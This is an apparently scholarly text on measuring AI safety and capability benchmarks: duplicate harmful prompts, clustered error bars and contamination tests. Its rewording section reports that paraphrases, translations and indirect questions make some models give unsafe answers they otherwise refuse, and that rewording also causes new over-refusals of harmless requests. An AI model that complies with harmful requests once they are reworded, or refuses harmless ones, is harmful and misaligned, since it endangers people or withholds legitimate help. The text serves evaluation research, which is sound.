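All three methods tend to produce repetition. A language model wrote AdvBench, a widely used list of 520 harmful instructions from 2023. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, found that 24 of its prompts ask how to make a bomb. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *SORRY-Bench*, point out that all of its prompts are worded as instructions rather than questions.

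Benchmarks also borrow from each other. According to Röttger and colleagues, 58% of the datasets published in 2024 took some or all of their items from older ones. In *JailbreakBench* (2024), 45 of the 100 requests come from earlier lists, including 18 from AdvBench. Good scores on several benchmarks are therefore not independent evidence. The borrowing can be hard to detect. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) pooled 1,973 prompts from five benchmarks and found only 27 repeats. But the pool included both AdvBench and StrongREJECT, which takes about 31 prompts from AdvBench, so some reworded copies probably went undetected.

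*Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) compared the prompts in AdvBench with one another. At a similarity threshold of 0.95, over 45% were near-identical to at least one other prompt. At a looser threshold of 0.85, about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% in an equally large sample of school mathematics problems.

These percentages depend heavily on the measure of similarity. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, used a filter that compares strings of characters, and it removed only 29 of AdvBench's 520 prompts even at a looser threshold of 0.9. If 45% of the prompts had been near-identical by that measure, the filter would probably have removed more than 100. A threshold of 0.95 therefore means little unless the auditor also names the measure. Duplicates also make error bars too narrow. *FUSE* (2026) counts 38 redundant queries in a set of 200, so the error bars for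 that set should be about 11% wider.

### What counts as the same request?

The tests for rotation do not work for wording, because rewordings do not form a group and nobody can draw one uniformly at random. A chain of paraphrases, each close to the last, can end in a different request. To define a random wording, an auditor has to decide which changes leave the request the same and how often each wording should occur.

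The effect of rewording can depend heavily on which rewrites count as the same request. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests and What to Do* (2026) tested eight models on original and rewritten requests for help with scientific misconduct. Refusals rose from 52% to 88% when a request for help became a question about whether the act was acceptable. The models still recognized at least 94% of the rewritten requests as misconduct, so a check on topic alone would have accepted them. But a person who asks whether something is acceptable wants a judgment, not help, and most auditors would probably call that a different request. A second change, stating openly which facts the user wanted to hide, is harder to classify. It raised refusals from 49% to 65%, but it also gave the models information that a real user might leave out.

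A refusal score depends on how common each wording is whenever a model refuses some wordings more often than others. Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful instructions and 85% of the same requests phrased as questions. The correct overall score is 94% if 90% of users give instructions and the rest ask questions, and 86% if those proportions are reversed.

The simplest population of wordings to define is a fixed list. Xie and colleagues rewrote each of SORRY-Bench's 440 requests in 20 other forms, including questions, slang, misspellings and translations. An average over these forms is well defined, but it counts rare forms as much as common ones. Real conversations would provide realistic weights, but Röttger and colleagues found very few datasets that contain such conversations. *AILuminate* (2025), which describes a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, explains that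 user privacy makes such prompts almost impossible to collect.

### Comparing wordings in pairs

After choosing the forms, the auditor can use a paired design, in which the model receives every form of every request. The logic of the randomization test then applies again, because the two operations of swapping a pair of forms and leaving them alone do make a group. If wording makes no difference, a request that gets one safe and one unsafe answer is equally likely to get the unsafe one under either form. McNemar's test, which Song and colleagues used on video benchmarks, checks whether these requests split evenly between the two forms.

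In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini 370 harmful requests in English and in Chinese translation. For 24 requests, the answer was safe in English but unsafe in Chinese, and for two it was the reverse. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 95,000 tries.

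McNemar's test detects only a net change. If 13 requests became unsafe and another 13 became safe, the p-value would be 1, even though 26 outcomes had changed. To measure changes in both directions, an auditor can divide the variance of the outcomes into three parts:

total variance = variance between requests + average variance between wordings of a request + average variance between repeats of a wording

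The approach comes from generalizability theory. This theory splits the error in a test score into a separate part for each source, such as the tasks or the raters (*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, 2026).

Suppose an auditor writes 100 requests in two wordings each and tries every wording once. Both answers are safe for 80 requests, both are unsafe for 10, and the other 10 requests get one of each. If unsafe answers score 1 and safe ones score 0, the total variance is 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.1275. The variance within requests is 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.025, or about 20% of the total.

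That 20% may come from chance rather than wording. One model might always respond the same way to the same prompt, with wording deciding the outcome for ten requests. Another might ignore wording, always refuse 75 requests, always answer five, and refuse each of the remaining 20 with a probability of one half every time. On average, those 20 would add five requests with two safe answers, five with two unsafe answers and ten with one of each, producing the same table. Running each prompt several times would distinguish the two models.

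In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) applied a two-part version of this split to tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding. Changes that kept the meaning, such as typos and paraphrases, accounted for up to half of the variance in a model's performance. They ran each prompt only once, so they treat their figures as upper limits on the effect of wording.

Many outcomes can change when a prompt is repeated word for word. Larsen ran 876 harmful prompts 20 times each on four small open models and labeled each response as a refusal, partial help or full help. For 18% to 28% of the prompts, depending on the model, the label changed at least once. Even at a temperature of zero, where a model always picks the most likely next word, 5% to 12% of labels changed. Larsen attributes this to tiny differences in computation and to inconsistency in the model that assigned the labels.

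### Five models and five wordings

After removing duplicates, Zhou and colleagues had 370 requests from two widely reused lists, AdvBench and HarmBench. They prepared four other forms of each request: a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of Chinese and English, and an indirect question. All five models received the same text at temperature zero. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged whether each answer contained useful harmful content. Its judgments agreed well with a human annotator's on a sample of 185 answers (Cohen's kappa was 0.86, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

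| Model | Unsafe, original wording | Unsafe, worst single form | Unsafe in at least one form | Newly unsafe after rewording | New over-refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6% | 13.5% | 16.8% | 9.2% | 6.0% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 7.0% | 12.4% | 7.0% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 15.1% | 20.5% | 5.4% | 14.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 14.9% | 27.8% | 13.0% | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 20.0% | 25.1% | 6.2% | 18.0% |

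No form was consistently more dangerous than the others. Zhou and colleagues ran 20 McNemar tests, one for each combination of new form and model, and corrected for the number of tests. Six were significant. Five of those showed fewer unsafe answers after rewording, and one, the Chinese translation for GPT-4o-mini, showed more. But the tests could easily have missed smaller effects. The median test had 26 changed outcomes, which gives 80% power only if the net change is nearly four percentage points, even before the correction.

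However, different requests failed under different forms. Between 5.4% and 13.0% of requests were safe in the original wording and unsafe in at least one other. Five attempts give a model more chances to fail than one, so Zhou and colleagues tested whether chance could explain the increase by repeating the original wording five times on GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3. None of the 370 requests became newly unsafe, which is good evidence that the wording caused the changes in those two models. The other three models still need the same check, because Larsen's models varied at temperature zero.

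Errors by the judge could explain part of the increase. If it wrongly marked a random 1% of safe answers as unsafe, four extra forms would add nearly four percentage points. Its errors probably cluster on the same borderline requests, which would reduce the effect. However, repeating the original wording cannot reveal errors that depend on the form. Changes in meaning seem to matter less. The judge rated 82% of the indirect questions, and 92% to 94% of the requests in each of the other forms, as keeping the original intent. Excluding the requests that did not keep it lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's total only from 27.8% to 25.9%.

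Zhou and colleagues conclude that the original wording gives too optimistic a score. They are right if the score is meant to show that a model refuses a request however it is phrased. But the original wording can give too pessimistic a score if the aim is to measure how a model responds on average across wordings. Gemini 2.5 Pro's unsafe rate averaged 10.2% across all five forms, compared with 14.9% on the original, and the averages for Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 were also lower than their original rates.

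On average, testing one form of each request revealed 53% of the requests that were unsafe in at least one of the five forms. Testing two forms revealed 73%, three revealed 85% and four revealed 93%. Three wordings may not be enough for other benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues warn that their forms are "not a sample from a defined population", and three of the four new forms were made with the same translation software. A more varied set might well have exposed more failures.

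Rewording also made models refuse some harmless requests. In a parallel test with 250 safe prompts, 6% to 18% were answered in the original wording but refused in at least one other. The harmful and harmless prompts covered different topics, so their percentages are only roughly comparable, but together they suggest that rewording can turn refusals into answers and answers into refusals. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may be more or less consistent.

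### Public prompts and new ones

Some evaluations go beyond rewording and use new requests. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten safety filters, which are models that sort requests into harmful and harmless before they reach a chatbot. The best filter overall, Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 91.0% of 1,300 public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of 145 new ones. WildGuard-7B's accuracy fell from 87.1% to 41.5%, and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's from 56.2% to 49.7%.

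Young's figures imply that on harmful prompts alone, Qwen3Guard-8B scored about 90% on the public set and between 29% and 36% on the new one. The difference in the number of harmless prompts, about 500 in the public set and only ten in the new one, therefore does not explain the gap. The gap is also too large to be explained by the small number of new prompts, which gives a margin of error of about eight points.

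The scores may have dropped because the new prompts were harder. Young wrote them for the study, partly in styles expected to succeed, and they stated their harmful purpose less openly. Alternatively, the filters may have trained on the public prompts, or learned the usual style of such prompts without having seen these particular ones. Young acknowledges that the data cannot distinguish between these explanations. Comparing the filters does not help either, because the two with the smallest gaps scored only 56% and 61% on the public prompts and so had less room to fall.

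To tell whether a model scores better on a prompt set because of prior exposure or because the prompts are easier, evaluators need two equally hard sets. MLCommons drew AILuminate's practice and official sets at random from the same pool, with 12,000 prompts in each. Developers can obtain the practice set, but the official set is confidential. Apart from chance, the two differ only in who can see them, so a model that does clearly better on the practice set has probably adapted to it.

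This design could still miss some adaptation. AILuminate's suppliers could write several prompts as variants of one seed, so a random draw can put variants of the same seed in both the practice and official sets. A model that had learned the practice variant might also do well on the official one, and the gap between its scores on the two sets would understate the adaptation. Keeping all variants of a seed in one set would avoid this.

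### How much depends on the scorer?

Two benchmarks can give different results because they ask for different things or because they judge the answers differently. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) separated these causes by testing 13 open models on all 25 pairings of prompt sets and scorers from five benchmarks. A scorer is the judging model plus its instructions and its threshold for "unsafe". Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers judged that same answer.

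The unsafe rates varied more across scorers than across prompt sets, with median standard deviations of 15.5 and 9.9 percentage points. But the scorer mattered more for only 8 of the 13 models (p = 0.05), and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive.

The clearest case is the ForbiddenQuestions benchmark. Its own scorer rated 97% of answers to its prompts unsafe, while the other four scorers rated between 12% and 45% of the same answers unsafe. JailbreakBench's scorer rated 20% of answers to JailbreakBench's prompts unsafe, but only 12% of answers to ForbiddenQuestions' prompts. Comparing the two benchmarks' headline figures, 97% and 20%, would give the opposite impression, that ForbiddenQuestions' prompts are far better at exposing unsafe behavior. A test of rewording therefore needs to use the same scorer for every version of a request, as Zhou and colleagues' study did.

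The choice of prompts and scorer also affects which model looks safer. In the crossed evaluation, the safest and least safe models mostly kept their ranks, but one finance-tuned model ranged over nine of the 13 positions. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) applies generalizability theory to five models and four benchmarks. About 59% of the variance came from models doing relatively well on some benchmarks and badly on others. The generalizability coefficient, which would be 1 if the models' average scores reflected only stable differences between them, was 0.25. Its 95% interval ran from 0 to 0.88, so five models were too few to show whether a combined safety score is reliable.

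Young and Moody (2026), in *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, reviewed 13 sets of requests for malicious code, and none came with a standard measure of how closely several judges agreed on what counted as a refusal. Without one, it is hard to tell whether a difference of a few points between two wordings is larger than the disagreement between two judges.

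## How many independent items does an evaluation set contain?

A model that refuses a harmful request in one wording usually refuses it in others, so testing five wordings of each of 370 requests gives an auditor much less information than testing 1,850 separate requests. The same is true whenever items share a source. A confusing passage makes every question about it harder. Prompts from one template succeed or fail partly because of the template, and coding tasks from one repository depend on the same libraries and conventions.

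A group of items with a common source is a cluster. The ten mugs with four near-identical photographs each were an extreme case, because all four photographs of a mug got the same result. In most clusters, the scores agree more often than they would by chance, but not always, and the size of the error bar depends on how often they agree.

### From correlation to effective sample size

The usual measure of this agreement is the intra-cluster correlation, ρ. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as the share of the total variance in scores that lies between clusters:

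ρ = variance between clusters / (variance between clusters + variance within clusters)

If ρ is 0, knowing an item's cluster doesn't help predict its score. If ρ is 1, all items in a cluster get the same score.

The design effect, a measure the statistician Leslie Kish introduced for surveys, is the variance of the average score divided by the variance it would have if all the items were independent. For clusters of m items each, it is

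design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

because each item has m − 1 companions in its cluster, and each of them adds ρ. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent items that would give the same precision.

Suppose an auditor fills in 50 templates in ten ways each, and a model refuses 95% of the resulting 500 harmful prompts. Suppose also that ρ is 0.3. If the model complies with one prompt, it then has a 33.5% chance of complying with another from the same template, compared with 5% for prompts in general. The calculation is

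design effect = 1 + 0.3 × 9 = 3.7

effective sample size = 500 / 3.7 ≈ 135

Treating the prompts as independent gives a standard error of √(0.95 × 0.05/500), or 0.97 percentage points, and a 95% interval of ±1.9 points. The correct interval is √3.7 times as wide, or ±3.7 points.

Writing more prompts from the same templates adds little to the effective size. With 100 prompts per template, the set would have 5,000 prompts but an effective size of only 163, and no number of extra prompts could raise that above 50/0.3, or 167. Spreading the original 500 prompts over 100 templates would raise the effective size to 227. An auditor with a limited budget should therefore spend it on new templates.

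Repeated answers to one prompt also form a cluster. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), four models answered each of 120 prompts five times. Within prompts, ρ was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers were equivalent to about 407 independent ones.

The unit being counted also matters. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) discusses Anthropic's report, in its model card for Claude 2, that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response more harmful than a reference refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in all, but counted only the prompts that produced such a response. The share of harmful responses, which matters more to users, can't be calculated from the card.

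### Miller's clustered standard error

An auditor who has the individual scores doesn't need to estimate ρ first. Current practice in language-model evaluation goes back to Miller, who in 2024 recommended a formula that social scientists already used:

SE_clustered = √( SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) )

Here SE is the ordinary standard error, n is the number of items, sᵢ is the score on item i and s̄ is the average score. The sum runs over all pairs of different items in the same cluster, counting each pair in both orders. When two items both score above or both score below the average, the product of their deviations is positive and the standard error grows. If scores within clusters are unrelated, the products roughly cancel.

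An equivalent method is to add up the deviations within each cluster, square each total, sum the squares, take the square root and divide by n. In the 500-prompt example, the model complied with 25 prompts, which gives a score of 95% and an average of 0.5 compliances per template. Suppose five templates had five compliances each. The sum of squares is 5 × 4.5² + 45 × 0.5² = 112.5, which gives a standard error of 2.1 points and an interval of ±4.2 points. If 25 templates had one each instead, the score would be the same but the interval would be only ±1.4 points.

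Miller applied the formula to Anthropic models' scores on three benchmarks. The last column below shows the number of questions divided by the square of the ratio.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Clustered error ÷ ordinary error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 3.05 | About 1,030 |
| MGSM (school mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 problems | 1.88 | About 710 |
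| RACE-H (reading comprehension) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 1.10 | About 2,890 |

RACE-H has just over a third as many questions as DROP but nearly three times the effective sample size, because it has more passages and only about three questions on each. These ratios depend on the models as well as the questions, so another model could have a different effective sample size on the same benchmark.

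### Do the scores really cluster?

A randomization test can check whether a suspected source affects the scores.

1. Compute the average score in each cluster, and the variance of those averages.
2. Shuffle the cluster labels among the items, keeping the number of items in each cluster the same.
3. Compute the variance again, and repeat the shuffle several thousand times.
4. Compute the p-value as in the earlier randomization tests, from the share of shuffles with a variance at least as large as the real one.

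When each item is scored right or wrong and all clusters are the same size, counting the pairs of failures that share a cluster gives the same p-value. If the 25 failures come from five templates, with five failures in each, there are 50 such pairs. Shuffling gives 5.4 on average and would practically never give 50.

De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *DiagnosticIQ* for an industrial maintenance benchmark. They generated 5,180 of its questions from 118 expert-written rules, about 44 per rule. If a model were equally good at every rule, its accuracy would vary between rules with a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. The actual standard deviation averaged 22 points. Intervals that treated the rule as the unit were 3.2 times as wide as intervals that treated the questions as independent, which implies an effective sample size of roughly 500 questions.

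De Silva and colleagues give a ρ of 0.90 and an effective sample of about 130, but these figures don't fit the rest of their results. With ρ that high, models would get nearly all or nearly none of the questions right for most rules. But only 7.3% of the combinations of rule and model had an accuracy of exactly 0% or 100%, and the 22-point spread in accuracy implies a ρ of about 0.25.

### Comparing two models

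An auditor comparing two models on the same questions needs to know whether the per-question differences between their scores cluster. The design effect for a single score is the wrong correction here, because a confusing passage lowers both models' scores and most of its effect disappears when the auditor subtracts one from the other on each question. *Who Gets Named* points out that widening the comparison's interval by the single-score design effect would correct it in the wrong direction.

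Correlation between questions on the same subject can reduce the effective number of independent items. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared neighboring models in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. The median within-subject correlation (ρ) of the differences between two models' scores was only 0.001, but with about 859 questions per subject, this gave a design effect of 1.88, meaning that a comparison needed 1.88 times as many questions as it would if they were independent. For the models in fourth and fifth place, the design effect was 31.5, because the gap between them came mainly from particular subjects. This raised the number of questions needed to separate them from 432 to 13,621, more than the benchmark contains. After the correction for correlation, the benchmark was too small to separate six of the nine neighboring pairs,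 up from four.

Whether this correction is appropriate depends on the claim. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites work by the economist Alberto Abadie and colleagues showing that the need for clustering depends on how the data were sampled, not only on whether scores are correlated. If the claim is about those 14 subjects, they are the whole population, and an advantage concentrated in two of them is still a real advantage on average. If the claim is about academic knowledge in general, the subjects are a sample and the correction is needed. Similarly, the 500-prompt example needs its wider interval if the auditor wants to make a claim about untried templates.

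When De Silva and colleagues compared models on DiagnosticIQ rule by rule, they found no significant difference among the four closest frontier models. For the top two, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, p was 0.51. Claude Opus 4.6 had seemed to be clearly ahead on Elo rating, which scores models by their head-to-head wins on individual questions. It was rated 1727 (95% interval 1711 to 1742) and GPT-5.4 was rated 1692 (1678 to 1708), but these intervals were calculated as if questions from the same rule were independent.

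### Finding clusters when nobody recorded the sources

Many published sets have no record of which template or document each item came from. Researchers usually group the items by text similarity instead, which is how the near-copies in AdvBench were found.

Such a check in September 2026 found the 38 redundant queries among *FUSE*'s 200. It measured the proportion of eight-character sequences that two queries shared and treated pairs above 0.80 as near-copies. All the redundancy was among 66 queries from a single set of questions about laboratory protocols. These formed 28 groups, the largest of which had 12, 9 and 7 queries. The other 134 queries were all distinct, so *FUSE* has 162 effectively unique queries.

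*FUSE*'s correction makes intervals 1.11 times as wide, which is right if each of the 162 groups counts once. In a plain average over all 200 queries, though, the group of 12 counts 12 times. If near-copies always get the same score, the design effect for that average is 2.43, the effective sample size is 82 and the interval should be 1.56 times as wide. The effective sample size can therefore be much smaller than the number of unique items when a few groups are much bigger than the rest.

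In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026) infer the clusters and the score together. Their model, first released in October 2025, uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together.

1. Choose a possible number of clusters, and group the prompts into that many by the similarity of their embeddings.
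2. Assume that all the prompts in a cluster have the same probability of success, and calculate how well this fits the results.
3. Repeat for many possible numbers of clusters.
4. Average the results, giving more weight to the numbers that fit better and counting each cluster equally within each result.

Llewellyn and colleagues tested a statistical model that accounts for clusters of prompts. They used four sets of 36 to 64 attack prompts and ran each prompt 25 times on two small language models. Counting every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. The statistical model's predictions for held-out prompts had errors 4% to 73% smaller than those of methods that ignored the clusters.

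The results depend on the embedding. For one attack on one model, clustering reduced the prediction error by 37% with a neural embedding but by only 6% with one based on word frequencies. Similar wording doesn't guarantee similar scores, since changing one word can make a harmful request harmless. An auditor can run the shuffle test on the inferred clusters to check whether they predict the scores better than random groups do. If not, the clusters don't justify widening the interval. Reporting the interval for several embeddings or thresholds would show how much it depends on these choices.

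Some of this model's intervals are narrower than the ordinary ones, so they aren't a replacement for Miller's. For one set of attacks, the ordinary interval for the success rate was 22% to 40%, and the model's was 24% to 28%. The narrower interval accounts for uncertainty about the success rates of the clusters in the set, but not about which clusters the set's creators happened to include.

Llewellyn and colleagues also measured how strongly prompts cluster in 15 benchmarks or parts of benchmarks. They used the Hopkins statistic, which compares the distance from a prompt to its nearest neighbor with the distance from a random point to its nearest prompt. Evenly scattered prompts would score about 0.5. Every set scored above 0.6, and world history questions scored highest, at 0.896. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because ordinary text never spreads evenly through embedding space.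 A score of 0.65 may mean only that the prompts are all in English and on related topics.

### Too few items or too few clusters

Miller's intervals rely on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent observations approximately follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that many evaluations are too small for this approximation. In their simulations with 100 independent questions, intervals meant to contain the true accuracy 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. For independent items, the Wilson interval fixes this problem and is just as easy to compute.

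Reliable intervals are harder to get when items are clustered. Bowyer and colleagues simulated clustered sets of up to 100 questions, and neither ordinary intervals nor intervals adjusted for clustering were reliable. Only a Bayesian model that gave each cluster its own success rate, and estimated from the data how much those rates vary, had the right coverage at every size. The simulated data came from the same model that this method assumes, so it was bound to do well. When they tried some mismatched assumptions, the Bayesian intervals generally still did no worse than the ordinary ones.

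Perfect scores are a problem for safety evaluations. If the model refuses all 500 prompts, every score equals the average, so both the ordinary and the clustered standard error are zero. If the prompts are independent, 500 refusals rule out a compliance rate above 0.6% with 95% confidence. If every template succeeds or fails as a whole, there are only 50 independent observations, and the limit is 5.8%. The results can't show which limit is more accurate because there are no failures to check for clustering, so the auditor has to take ρ from tests of other models or assume a cautiously high value. Kaur recommends reporting ρ, or an upper bound on it, next to every such result.

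A large set can also have too few clusters. Didenko and colleagues cite a common rule of thumb of at least about 50 clusters, from the econometricians Colin Cameron and Douglas Miller. With fewer, the clustered standard error tends to be too small. With 11 to 20 clusters, a test that should give false alarms 5% of the time gives them 8% to 12% of the time. The 50 templates in the example just meet the minimum, while the 14 subjects in MMLU-Pro fall well short.

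*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a free Python library that computes intervals by repeatedly drawing whole clusters at random, with replacement. This handles correlation within clusters correctly, but 12 clusters contain little information about how clusters vary, and redrawing them more times doesn't add any.

The worst case is a single cluster. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) describes CropEnterprise, a set of 56 coding tasks that all come from one repository. Deviations from an average always add up to zero, so with one cluster Miller's formula would give a standard error of exactly zero for any model, even though the set contains no information about how scores vary between repositories.

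### When the mix of sources is wrong for the claim

Coding benchmarks differ widely in how many repositories they cover. The SWE-bench Verified counts below come from *SWE-ABS* (2026), and the DeepSWE and SWE-EVO counts come from *MemTrace* (2026).

| Benchmark | Tasks | Repositories | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 12 | 231 tasks (46%) from Django |
| CropChat | 242 | 61 | 77 tasks (32%) from the two largest |
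| DeepSWE | 113 | 91 | At most 23 tasks from any one |
| SWE-EVO | 48 | 7 | Not listed |
| CropEnterprise | 56 | 1 | All tasks from one |

SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix real problems in open-source Python projects. Django, a framework for building websites, supplies nearly half the tasks. SymPy supplies another 75, Sphinx 44, and Flask only one. Together, Django, SymPy and Sphinx account for 70% of the benchmark.

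Such uneven clusters also make the simple formula for the design effect misleading. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* suggests using the average cluster size for m, which is reasonable when clusters are similar in size. Here the average repository has 42 tasks, but the average task comes from a repository with 129, so m should be 129. If ρ were 0.05, the effective sample size would be 67 with m = 129, compared with 165 with m = 42.

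A correctly calculated interval may still be centered on the wrong number. Suppose a model solves 80% of the Django tasks and 60% of the tasks from every other repository. Its score is 69%, but its average over the 12 repositories, counting each equally, is 62%. Accounting for clustering widens the interval and adding tasks in the same proportions would narrow it, but both leave it centered on 69%.

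Neither 69% nor 62% is right for every purpose. A company that works mostly with Django might want to give it even more weight. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) made use of the imbalance by building a separate set of Django tasks. If gains on SWE-bench Verified carry over to new tasks at all, they should carry over to new Django tasks, because Django supplies 46% of the benchmark. A failure on those tasks would therefore be especially strong evidence that the gains don't carry over.

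When a set includes every relevant source, reweighting can correct the mix. In DiagnosticIQ, 58% of the questions are about air-handling units. Giving each of the 16 equipment types equal weight lowers the leading model's score from 77.4% to 73.5%. De Silva and colleagues kept the original mix because air-handling units are also the most common equipment in the buildings they had in mind, but they report balanced scores as well.

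Reweighting can't make up for missing sources. All 12 repositories in SWE-bench Verified are Python projects, but 72% of CropChat's tasks come from repositories written mainly in TypeScript or Go. No weighting of the 12 repositories shows how well a model writes those two languages.

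## How can one test whether a model has already met the evaluation items?

Error bars show how much a score would vary with other items like those in the set, but not whether the model trained on the set. Most developers keep their training data secret, so outsiders usually can't search it for evaluation items. They can instead look for signs of contamination in the model's behavior, such as memory of the order in which the items were published.

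### The order test

A benchmark is usually released as a file that lists its items in a fixed order. If the items are exchangeable, a model that never saw the file should assign that order a higher probability than other orders only by chance. A model that trained on the file may have learned the order of the items. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) bases a randomization test on this difference.

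1. Join the items into one long text in the published order.
2. Compute the text's log-likelihood, which is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to each successive piece of text.
3. Shuffle the items, compute the log-likelihood again, and repeat this many times.
4. Compute p as in the earlier randomization tests, counting the shuffles that are at least as likely as the published order.

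If the published order is more likely than all of 99 shuffles, p is 1/100, or 0.01. That is the lowest value 99 shuffles can give, which is a problem for an auditor who tests many benchmarks and needs a strict threshold. Oren and colleagues therefore also cut the file into about 50 consecutive pieces and shuffle only within each piece. A t-test then checks whether the published order is more likely than the average shuffle across the pieces. This version gave one p-value of 2 in 100 billion, which the simple version could reach only with about 50 billion shuffles.

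To measure the test's power, they trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on Wikipedia text mixed with ten test sets. The version of the test that uses pieces detected all seven sets that appeared in the training data at least ten times, and none of the three that appeared once. In a follow-up experiment, detection required around four copies. They then tested four public models of the time, including Llama 2 and Mistral-7B, and found little evidence of contamination. The lowest p-value, 0.001 for Mistral-7B on a set of science questions, was borderline after allowing for the number of tests.

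The test performed less well in later work. *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers* (2024) describes models deliberately trained on benchmarks, including translated ones. The order test detected contamination only in the models trained on the original version of MathQA and in one trained on a German version of MMLU. One likely reason is that developers usually shuffle the examples when they fine-tune a model, so it can learn every answer without learning the order. The same would be true if the items reached the training data on separate web pages.

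Passing the order test is therefore only weak evidence that a model never saw a benchmark, though passing several different tests is somewhat better evidence. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, needed uncontaminated models for an experiment, so they screened 14 models with the order test and two other methods and kept the 10 that passed all three on every benchmark.

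### Files that were never in random order

The order test assumes that the items in the file are in random order. Suppose a file lists ten harmful requests and then ten benign ones. Language models predict later text from earlier text, and after several harmful requests, another harmful one is a better guess than a benign one. A model that has never seen the file may therefore give the sorted version a higher likelihood than most shuffles of it, and the test would falsely indicate contamination.

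Oren and colleagues ran into this problem with MMLU, which consists of 57 files on different subjects. The test flagged 14 files for GPT-2, which is older than MMLU, or for BioMedLM, which was trained only on biomedical literature. At a 5% cut-off, we would expect the test to flag five or six files by chance across two clean models. Some of the files were therefore probably not in random order, and Oren and colleagues excluded all 14.

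The Wald–Wolfowitz runs test, from 1940, can reveal such sorting without using a model. A run is an unbroken stretch of items with the same label. With a items of one kind and b of the other in random order,

expected runs = 1 + 2ab/(a + b)

variance = 2ab(2ab − a − b) / ((a + b)²(a + b − 1))

For the file with ten harmful requests followed by ten benign ones, the expected number of runs is 11 and the variance is 4.74, which gives a standard deviation of 2.18. The file has only two runs, so

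z = (2 − 11)/2.18 ≈ −4.1

Only 2 of the 184,756 possible arrangements of the labels have so few runs. Too many runs are also suspicious. A file that alternates strictly between harmful and benign has 20 runs and a z of +4.1.

The runs test checks only the feature that the auditor chooses. A file can pass the test for harmfulness and still be sorted by topic, length or source, so it makes sense to test several features. For a numerical feature such as length, the two labels can be "above the median" and "below the median". If the file is sorted, the auditor can still run the order test by shuffling only within each block. In the example, this means shuffling the ten harmful requests and the ten benign ones separately. The best solution is for benchmark authors to shuffle their items before release and say that they did, as Oren and colleagues recommend.

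Test suites for random-number generators check for many more kinds of pattern, but several of the tests in NIST's suite need about a million bits, and a file of 520 prompts labeled harmful or benign provides only 520. These suites also check that zeros and ones are about equally common, so they would reject a file with 90% harmful prompts even if its authors had shuffled it well.

A model that can't have trained on the benchmark is a useful check too. Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026), in *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks*, applied the order test to models that answer questions about medical images. On PathVQA, a set of pathology questions, the test gave a p-value of 0.002 for LLaVA-OneVision, but it also gave 0.0016 for BLIP-2, a 2023 model with no known medical training. Xu and colleagues concluded that the signal came from the file, which groups questions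 by source slide. On SLAKE-En, a set of radiology questions, Qwen2.5-VL had a p-value of 0.0005, while BLIP-2 and a second baseline showed no significant signal (p = 0.31 and 0.97).

Xu and colleagues consider their strongest evidence to be OmniMedVQA, where all five medical and general models had p-values below 0.003 and BLIP-2 had 1.000. But a clean model is very unlikely to get 1.000 on a randomly ordered file. That value means practically every shuffle was at least as likely as the published order, which under exchangeability is about as improbable as a p-value near zero. When they sorted the items by a scrambled code instead, BLIP-2's p-value was an ordinary 0.31. The published order therefore seems to affect the result even for a model that probably never saw it, which makes the other five results harder to interpret.

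### When the model's probabilities are hidden

Outsiders can't run the order test on most of the strongest models, because commercial services reveal few or none of the probabilities it needs. Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026) use only the model's output in *Uncovering the Tells*. They ask the model to continue an item at selected points, first on its own and then after excerpts from three other items in the same dataset. The excerpts tend to improve predictions on unfamiliar text, but they often disrupt the recall of memorized text. An audit of 100 items with 16 points each takes 3,200 queries.

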